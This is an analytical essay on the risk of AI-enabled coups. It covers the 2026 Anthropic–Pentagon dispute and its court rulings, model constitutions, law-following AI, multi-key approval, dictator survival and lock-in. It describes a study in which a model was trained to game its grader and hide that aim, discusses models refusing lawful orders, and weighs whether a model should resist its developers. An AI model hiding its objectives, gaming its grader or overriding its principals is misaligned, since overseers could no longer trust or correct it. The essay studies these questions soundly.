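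Slow adoption by armies would block the head of state's simplest route. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the website Metaculus who see a 30 percent chance that by 2030 a G20 country will field a lethal AI weapon with no human involved in its decisions. A robot force that could hold a capital city would require far more than one such weapon. Maven spread quickly through the US military, but it still needs soldiers to carry out the strikes.

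Keeping robots out of the army would not remove the danger entirely, because some heads of state have dismantled democracies gradually without them. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A leader who takes power this way needs censors, investigators and loyal officials more than soldiers, and AI may be able to do much of their work before it can do the work of soldiers. But such a takeover is slow, so opponents have more opportunities to organise and vote.

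The lack of precedent is a fair reason to doubt that a small group could take power this way. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies, and none relied on machines in place of people. Davidson said he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state. He thought this was because the weapons need soldiers, whom the army trains, and because armies buy from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a monopoly on the best AI could remove the need for several companies to conspire.

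Private owners of armed force have sometimes used it to take power when a government was too weak to stop them. The East India Company conquered much of India, and in 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the president of the Comoros with a few dozen men. Neither case shows that a company could take over a rich democracy, since both relied on human fighters and the Comoros was a tiny, poor state.

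### Estimates of likelihood

The summary of The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, gives an estimated 10 percent likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. It does not specify a country or whether a failed attempt would count. Spread evenly, that is about one chance in 285 each year, but most of the danger would presumably come after the necessary machines existed.

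This number is a personal judgement, because there is no record of similar events to check it against. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, or armies to insist on human soldiers, should put it lower. The estimate also depends on how many leaders would take the opportunity, a question Davidson and his co-authors deliberately left open.

The announcement post *AI-enabled coups* describes the risk of such coups as comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself, and much more neglected. Davidson told AXRP that he would rank coups just behind an AI takeover and ahead of terrorist attacks with AI-designed diseases. He reasoned that very many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI by default, while few people want to kill everyone and those few can be denied access. He added that he had not thought deeply about the comparison with terrorism.

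## What restrains the owners, and what more has been proposed?

When an army buys AI instead of building it, the supplier can try to limit how the army uses it. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, and their 2026 dispute is the best-documented test of whether such limits hold.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive hacking. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets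 without a person deciding.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see what Pentagon staff asked the model to do. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at first. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work while the limits were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026, in a memo with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

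### The emails and the deadline

From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about the clause by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails became public at the end of June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, a report on their release, concludes that the two men were fighting over guardrails, not access to Claude.

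Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a job in which mistakes could be so grave. He wrote that he based these judgements on knowing how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael asked him to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

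Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. An Anthropic executive who was there gave an account that the government has not disputed. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Rita Lin, the California judge, later observed that the second threat implied that the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

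Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

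The Pentagon completed the formal paperwork on 3 March. In a four-page memo giving its reasons, Michael described Claude as a black box, controlled by a hostile party, that might contain backdoors. On 4 March he wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." By then more than a hundred business customers were contacting Anthropic with doubts, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue that year.

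### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
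| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

In California, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology, and Michael's memo had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason to treat it as a greater risk. She also found no evidence for the technical fears. Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she thought the company could easily have cleared up this misunderstanding if anyone had asked it first.

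The Washington court had been more cautious from the start, declining in April to suspend the ban while it considered the case. In reaching that decision, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

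In September the majority found "ample support" for the ban, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users from doing some tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the result depended on the word "manipulate", which the majority took to cover anything a supplier does to alter how a product works, whatever the motive. The majority also held that the Pentagon had dropped Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop saboteurs such as foreign adversaries, not an American company that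 openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The two laws differ enough that both courts may have read theirs correctly. The courts' accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile. The refusals in the California record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The remaining concern was that Anthropic might put something unwelcome into a later version, which any company that updates its software could do.

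For now the Pentagon has most of what it wanted. It can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. But ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. The California court's permanent injunction against the other measures still stands, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

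On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public at the start of December.

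### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument appeals to democracy. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress and the courts can check both, but nobody elects Amodei. A private supplier that can forbid lawful operations holds part of the state's power over war, and people who fear the owners of AI have as much reason as anyone to dislike that. An army also buys from thousands of firms, and its officers can't plan a battle around each firm's ethical rules.

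Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made this case in court and again after the California ruling. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, lists him as the only outside party to file a brief for the government. Anthropic's outside supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of vital software keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

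As an example of that uncertainty, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders expected officers to call the company for permission in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack would be right to find this absurd. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the two limits, and took the remark about calling as an offer to make exceptions.

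The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never contested. It is a much weaker justification for telling every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company. Other suppliers will notice that a government able to ruin a company for refusing is no longer bargaining with it.

Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is older than the technology. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But much surveillance is legal. Since 2018 the police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company, yet agencies have bought similar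 data from commercial brokers without one. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it had searched purchased location data on Americans five times in two and a half years. That falls short of mass surveillance, but an agency could build a mass surveillance system by combining such data with everything else on sale, for every phone in the country, without any change in the law on buying data.

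If the Pentagon wants neither use, Anthropic's limits would hardly have constrained it, so the quarrel was mostly about who decides. The best arguments on both sides support having Congress write the two limits into law. Voters could then hold someone responsible for the limits, which would bind every supplier and every defense secretary.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI reached agreements with the Pentagon. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a July statement of principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said its contracts exclude both uses that Anthropic had refused. It also said companies should help inform decisions about military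 AI, "not make them alone", and that it supports legislation on the riskiest uses.

That makes it puzzling that the Pentagon accepted one company and punished the other. The wording of OpenAI's contract may be part of the explanation. The extract OpenAI published in February allows all lawful purposes, and bars its systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules. OpenAI has replied that the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract.

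Google's agreement seems to be similar. The Information reported in April that the agreement allows any lawful government purpose, states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, and gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. By June the Pentagon was testing all three companies' models as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon and deprived it of a model that Hegseth himself had praised, but the Pentagon could still seek models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons from other companies.

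### Limits inside the model

A supplier that can't see how its customer uses a model can't tell when the customer breaks the contract, but a limit trained into the model doesn't depend on the supplier watching.

Anthropic's constitution contains a short list of things Claude must never do, however good the argument for them. One is to help any person or group, explicitly including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic reasons that if AI can replace the people who might have refused to help, Claude should refuse in their place. This is close to the third step of the claim about owners.

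Claude has to use judgement in less flagrant cases, and the constitution suggests questions for it to ask. Is someone gaining power by a process widely accepted as fair, such as winning an election, or by fraud and coercion? Will courts, a free press or voters still be able to check that power? Is the plan open, or does it depend on secrecy? If Claude finds itself persuaded that helping one group gain enormous power would be good, it should suspect that somebody has manipulated it.

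OpenAI's Model Spec has no rule as explicit as this one, but its 2025 revision commits the company not to let its models be used for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. Most coups would involve at least one of these. The Spec also forbids a model to pursue aims that nobody instructed it to pursue, including raising revenue for OpenAI and enforcing laws or morality on its own initiative. A model trained this way should not favour its maker, but whether it would recognise a slow, legal-looking seizure of power depends on how it interprets some very general wording.

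Neither document binds the company that wrote it. Employees who can retrain Claude can remove the rule, and Anthropic asks Claude not to resist. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody is training it without authority, or that the company itself is engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic chose this because a model that resisted its developers whenever it distrusted them would be dangerous if its judgement were wrong. As a result, a determined chief executive with a few loyal engineers could remove the safeguard. The constitution also does not fully cover all of Anthropic's specialised models, so it may not fully apply to Claude Gov.

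### Does this give a machine a veto?

Hegseth objected to a company having a veto over the military, and giving a machine that veto sounds worse. No court can question the machine about its reasons, and it may refuse because it has misunderstood.

Mistaken refusals could easily outnumber correct ones, because coups are rare. Suppose an army gives its AI a million orders, of which 100 belong to an attempted coup. If the model refuses 99 percent of the coup orders and wrongly refuses one lawful order in a thousand, it will refuse 99 coup orders and about 1,000 lawful ones, so roughly nine refusals in ten will be errors. An officer can put up with that in peacetime, but in a war some of those errors would get people killed, and commanders would soon ask for a model that never refuses.

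A machine that refuses an order has no veto if the officer can give the task to people instead. They can carry out a lawful order and may refuse to join a coup. A plotter can turn to them too, but he then needs their co-operation, which is what the rule was meant to ensure. This works only while the army keeps enough people who can do the job. Once it has replaced them, a refusal by the machines is final, and there is reason to worry whether or not the machines can refuse.

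A related worry is that a company gains a kind of power over the constitution if it defines "illegitimate" for every machine in the army. Publishing the definition helps, and so does limiting it to flagrant cases, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote.

The Washington ruling has also made such safeguards legally risky for a supplier. Katsas's majority counted restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as manipulation, whatever the motive, and gave weight to functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary". The judges were not considering a model that refuses to take part in a coup, and no contract would openly authorise a coup. But a secretary who wanted to get rid of such a model could use the same argument, and his own people would be the first to judge what the contract authorises.

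### Gaps in the law

The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

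The directive also requires designers to guard against losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. That covers a hacker, but not an authorised commander who turns the weapon on his own parliament. Since the directive is only department policy, a secretary can rewrite it, though Congress has asked to be told when that happens.

The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law in force, regulates uses such as sorting job applications, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private firm. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so national governments are responsible for regulating these systems. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

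In the United States the newest arrangement is a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it morally binding. Its main provisions concern how companies run themselves, so they may restrain a chief executive a little but do not restrain a president, who is to appoint its overseer, according to the Associated Press.

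### Machines that obey the law before their orders

A soldier who receives a plainly unlawful order has a duty to refuse it and can face trial for obeying. No law puts a machine in that position. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a core set of important laws, including criminal and constitutional law, even when their principals order otherwise. The law would give these agents duties but not rights, so nobody would have to decide whether they are persons. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and indifferent to the law. They think governments in particular should not use henchmen, because so many limits on the state depend on officials who refuse to break the law.

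The proposal has an advantage over a company's constitution, because legislatures and courts write the standard. The Pentagon also insists on being allowed every lawful use, so it has no obvious reason to object to a machine that refuses unlawful ones.

The main difficulty is that someone has to decide whether each order is legal. Inside the US executive branch, this is normally done by Justice Department lawyers, whom the president appoints. In 2002 they advised that brutal interrogation methods were legal, and they withdrew the opinion two years later. A president who controls these lawyers also controls any machine that accepts their advice. The alternative is for the machine to rely on its own reading of the law, but then it decides legal questions without anyone having appointed it to do so.

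A narrower version would have the machine refuse only when a court has already ruled against the order or when no honest lawyer could defend it. That would have covered the order to drag lawmakers out of the assembly in Seoul. It would not help against a ruler who changes the law first, as Hitler did in March 1933, when the German parliament gave his government the power to legislate without it. Law-following machines would then have enforced whatever laws his government made. They would protect a country best while its legislature and courts still work, which is also when they are easiest to require.

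### More suppliers and more signatures

Buying from several companies protects an army against a disloyal supplier, but it also lets a plotter inside the government look for one that will cooperate. If there are seven companies, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of agreeing to remove its model's refusals, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92 percent.

If the most dangerous orders need two models from different suppliers to agree, and the suppliers are fixed in advance, the plotter's chance of getting both falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The drawback is more wrong refusals, since either model can block a lawful order. The 9 percent figure also assumes that the models are independent. Real models are less so, because their makers train them on much the same text by similar methods, and a government that can pressure one company can also pressure the other.

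People can share control in the same way. American nuclear forces require two people to carry out a launch, although the president alone can order it. A similar rule could cover retraining a military model, changing its standing instructions or sending armed robots into the capital. Suppose any three of five officials can approve such an action, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of going along with a coup. The chance that at least three would go along is just under 1 percent. The rule need not cause much delay. If each official is reachable 90 percent of the time, at least three will be available in a real emergency more than 99 percent of the time.

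All of this depends on who picks the officials. A president who appoints all five will look for people who say yes, and the 1 percent figure will no longer hold. Some keys would have to belong to people he can't dismiss, such as judges or members of the opposition, and generals will object that such people know little about war. Approval can also become a formality. According to the officers who described Lavender, a person approved each name on that list in about 20 seconds.

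### Audits for hidden loyalty

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether inspectors can find an aim that a model conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers, and to hide that aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its inner workings and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

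The result is encouraging for the methods, but an auditor needs access that a disloyal owner would withhold, so the law would have to require it. The planted aim was also fairly simple, and a company with far better AI than its inspectors could probably hide an aim more carefully.

Audits are useful in fewer cases than their supporters sometimes suggest, because they can only uncover what someone has hidden. Michael's memo shows that the Pentagon already worries about secret biases in the models it buys, and it tests them before use. It has much less reason to check whether a model is too obedient to the Pentagon itself. If a president openly asks for robots that put his orders first, an auditor will only confirm that they do. That finding is still useful if it reaches Congress, so it matters a great deal who receives the auditor's report.

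### Sharing the best models

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. A legislature could use them to check a president's claims about an emergency, and a court could use them to go through a million documents in a week.

The usual objection to wide access is that it arms criminals, and Anthropic's experience with its cybersecurity model Mythos shows why developers take this seriously. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some of the organisations in a restricted trial found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one analyst using the model reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team several months. The organisations counted the flaws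 themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. Even so, such a list would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. When Anthropic brought a later version, Mythos 5.2, to Amazon's cloud service for US government work, it limited access there to public-sector security teams that had passed its vetting.

Sharing a model with legislators, judges and official auditors is much less risky than releasing it to everyone, because there are few of them and the developer can vet them. The harder problem is that the executive usually buys the models. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the US government through the General Services Administration, an agency that answers to the president. When Trump gave his order on 27 February, the agency immediately announced that it would suspend Anthropic's models on the AI platform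 it runs for other agencies. To check a president with the help of AI, Congress would need its own contract, which he could not cancel, and staff who knew how to use the models.

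## Is the risk catastrophic or only political?

Giving Congress its own AI contract, or asking five officials to approve each dangerous order, costs money and slows an army down. How much expense and delay to accept depends on how bad a failure would be, which is the fourth step of the claim about owners. People who disagree about this step often mean different things by "catastrophe".

### Fifty deaths or the whole future

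California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

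The Act expressly excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A president who seized power illegally could not use that exemption, though his own lawyers would make the first judgment about what was lawful. He would hardly need it, because robots that shoot protesters on his orders with ordinary ammunition have not evaded anyone's control, and a person is directing them. The Act's definition would not cover most cases in which a machine obeys the wrong person, though it might cover this president if he gave a general order and left the machines to carry it out alone.

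Other definitions set the number of deaths much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of one million and mentions a forecasting tournament that used 800 million, which is more people than any tyranny in history has killed.

Philosophers often define existential risk without counting deaths. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as "endurable", however horrible, because humanity could recover. But he counts a repressive world government that never ends as an existential risk, and suggests that a small group could form one if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also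 includes a dystopia that a few people enforce forever against everyone else's wishes.

The same event can therefore be a catastrophe under one definition and not under another.

| Event | SB 53 | More than a million deaths | Permanent loss of prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer and kills 60 people in one incident | Yes | No | No |
| A ruler with obedient robots kills two million people over ten years, then falls | Probably not | Yes | No |
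| A world ruler whom nobody can ever remove keeps his subjects alive and comfortable | No | No | Probably |

The last column also depends on whether we count lost potential or lost expected value, a choice Greaves (2023) examines in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under a dictator is worth 5, and a revolution has a 1 percent chance of success. Once the dictator takes power, humanity has kept its potential, because the best possible future is still worth 100, but the expected value has fallen to about 6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favors counting expected value because a stable world tyranny would be a disaster even if people kept a tiny chance of overthrowing it.

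Bostrom's definition has moral critics too. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that the definition should include genocide, because those who commit it want to remove some ways of being human from the earth for good. Bostrom counts genocide as terminal for its victims but local in scope. His terms are useful for distinguishing disasters that humanity can recover from and those it can't, but they are a bad guide to how much a wrong matters. His definition classes the Atlantic slave trade as endurable, though traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships over three and a half centuries.

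### What unchecked rulers have done

If a catastrophe is defined by a threshold of a million deaths, it is fairly easy to argue that the risk is catastrophic, because several regimes have killed more people than that without AI. R. J. Rummel, an American political scientist, estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He later raised the estimate to 262 million for the whole century, partly by adding famine deaths in China that he had previously thought unintended.

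Many specialists think Rummel's figures are far too high, because he combined published estimates of very uneven quality. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union. The historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on research in archives that opened after Rummel's main sources appeared, estimated that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. The two men covered different periods, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward range from about 15 million to 45 million. Estimates for Cambodia agree more closely, and 80,000 Hours notes that the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of the population in four years.

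Most dictators have killed far fewer people than this. In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino argued that mass killing is usually the policy of a small group of leaders who see it as a means to an end, such as defeating a guerrilla army, and that they don't need an enthusiastic public. If Valentino is right, an owner of obedient machines would need only a small group to decide on a mass killing, and fewer people than past leaders needed to carry it out.

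But Valentino's argument also gives some reassurance, because a ruler whom nobody can threaten has less to gain from killing. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that much repression exists to protect a ruler's position, though it adds that spite and fanaticism would remain. These motives seem to matter a lot, since the Nazis murdered about six million Jews, who were no threat to their rule.

The Chinese famine is harder to apply to AI. Frightened local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. Accurate reports from machines might have saved many lives, but better information helps only if the ruler wants to act on it. Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told him the truth in 1959, and Mao dismissed him.

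### How dictators lose power

Past tyrannies all ended or softened, so anyone who argues that a future one would be a permanent catastrophe has to explain why it would last. The economist Bryan Caplan took up this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He observed that revolts from below had rarely ended totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life. Germany's fell because it lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors didn't want to continue as before.

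Caplan therefore thought that such a regime could last if it solved the problem of succession and had no freer countries around it. Free countries are a military danger to a totalitarian state and also show its people and leaders that another life is possible. He guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He was thinking mainly of technologies such as life extension and genetic screening, but obedient machines fit his argument at least as well.

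Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 dictators of every kind who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes those who died naturally in office or stepped down under the rules.

| How the dictator fell | Number | What obedient machines might change |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | Fewer insiders would command armed people |
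| Popular uprising | 32 | Crowds would face forces that don't change sides |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Strikes and unpaid taxes would hurt him less |
| Assassination | 20 | Better surveillance would help him, but one killer might still succeed |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Little, if a stronger state is willing to act |

The top three rows account for 267 of the 303 cases, or 88 percent, and all of them depend on people inside the country whom the ruler needs or can't defeat. If his machines were loyal enough, these ways of removing him might no longer work. A few engineers could still carry out a coup, as long as the machines needed them.

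If, for illustration, dictators faced a 5 percent chance each year of falling in one of these five ways, fewer than one in a hundred would last a century. If machines completely prevented the top three and left the other two as likely as before, the yearly chance would drop to about 0.6 percent. A line of rulers who each took over smoothly from the last would then have a 55 percent chance of lasting 100 years, but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000. Such a regime could ruin the lives of everyone born under it and still end too soon to meet Bostrom's definition. To be permanent, it would have to prevent nearly every way of falling, including the foreign one.

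The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Opponents who can't organise a coup may put more effort into assassination. On the other hand, foreign intervention is already unlikely to remove the ruler of a powerful state. Vietnam's invasion ended Khmer Rouge rule in 1979, and Tanzania's removed Idi Amin from Uganda the same year, but nobody invaded the Soviet Union after it had nuclear weapons. Svolik also counted leaders, and regimes often outlast their leaders. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz reported in 2014 that fewer than half of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought down the regime.

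### Could a regime outlive its founder's death?

Lock-in means a political order that can no longer be changed from inside or outside. Rulers have long wanted it, but Caplan's problem of succession has usually prevented it, because heirs have their own opinions. AI might give a ruler something closer to an heir who never changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replaces its working systems with fresh copies of it.

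In a 2022 essay, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that digital storage could preserve such a system for millions of years or longer, because error correction can repair damaged data. For example, if each copy of a file has a 1 percent chance of damage in a year, the owner can keep three in separate places and repair any that differs from the other two. If damage to each copy is independent, the chance that two or more are damaged in the same year is about 0.03 percent. Keeping more copies and checking them more often can make that chance as low as the owner likes.

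This works for data, but a regime also has to apply its founder's wishes to situations he never imagined. Courts have disagreed for two centuries about what the American constitution means, although every copy has the same text. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a stored mind, unlike a stored text, could answer questions about new cases. That may work if the engineers aligned the mind properly and if it still gives sensible answers in a world very different from the one it was built in. No one has kept an AI system's aims fixed for even ten years while the world and the rest of its software changed.

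A ruler could also try to stop his subjects from ever wanting a change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers technology that could do this by shaping their preferences, and perhaps their children's. It also warns that lock-in could begin without a tyrant. Powerful countries might agree on a world government to manage a dangerous period, and AI could then hold everyone to a hurriedly written constitution for a very long time.

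### The case for an ordinary political problem

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anything so abrupt will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and persuading organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around them. In fields where mistakes kill people, caution and regulation slow adoption even more.

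Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power, along with inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, among the risks that matter even if AI is a normal technology. They object to policies that would restrict advanced AI to a few approved developers, because that would concentrate power further and leave society with single points of failure. They prefer to build resilience through many small defences that don't depend on predicting one disaster.

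If they are right about speed, the danger from owners looks like many earlier political problems. Voters would have several elections to respond, unions could bargain while employers still needed their members, and courts would have time to rule. Events in 2026 partly support them. Lawsuits led RealPage to change its software, though slowly, and American voters gave the president's opponents control of Congress.

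The argument from slow adoption is weaker for armies. Maven spread quickly, although much of its use is for office work. Adoption is also slow in dangerous fields partly because someone can insist on caution, and an owner may be able to dismiss that person. Pete Hegseth removed this kind of check when he cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff.

The AI Now Institute has a different reason for calling the problem political. In *Artificial Power* (2025), Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Kate Brennan argue that AI already concentrates power in a few companies, and that talk of superintelligence helps those companies. If a machine that can solve everything is only a few years away, then subsidies, data centres and weak regulation seem justified. Meanwhile, employers, landlords and government agencies use AI on people who never chose it. *Artificial Power* calls for stronger competition law, limits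 on the use of personal data, and workers who can bargain over how employers use AI.

This describes Uber's drivers and RealPage's tenants better than any story about a robot army does. It is also fair to ask who gains from a prediction, but a company's interest in a prediction doesn't make it false, and the companies have no obvious interest in predicting that their own executives might seize power. AI Now and those who fear a coup disagree less in practice than their tone suggests, since both want to break up exclusive control and force companies to disclose more. They disagree about what to do first, and about remedies that are useful only if extremely capable machines arrive, such as tests for hidden loyalty.

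### From concentration to catastrophe

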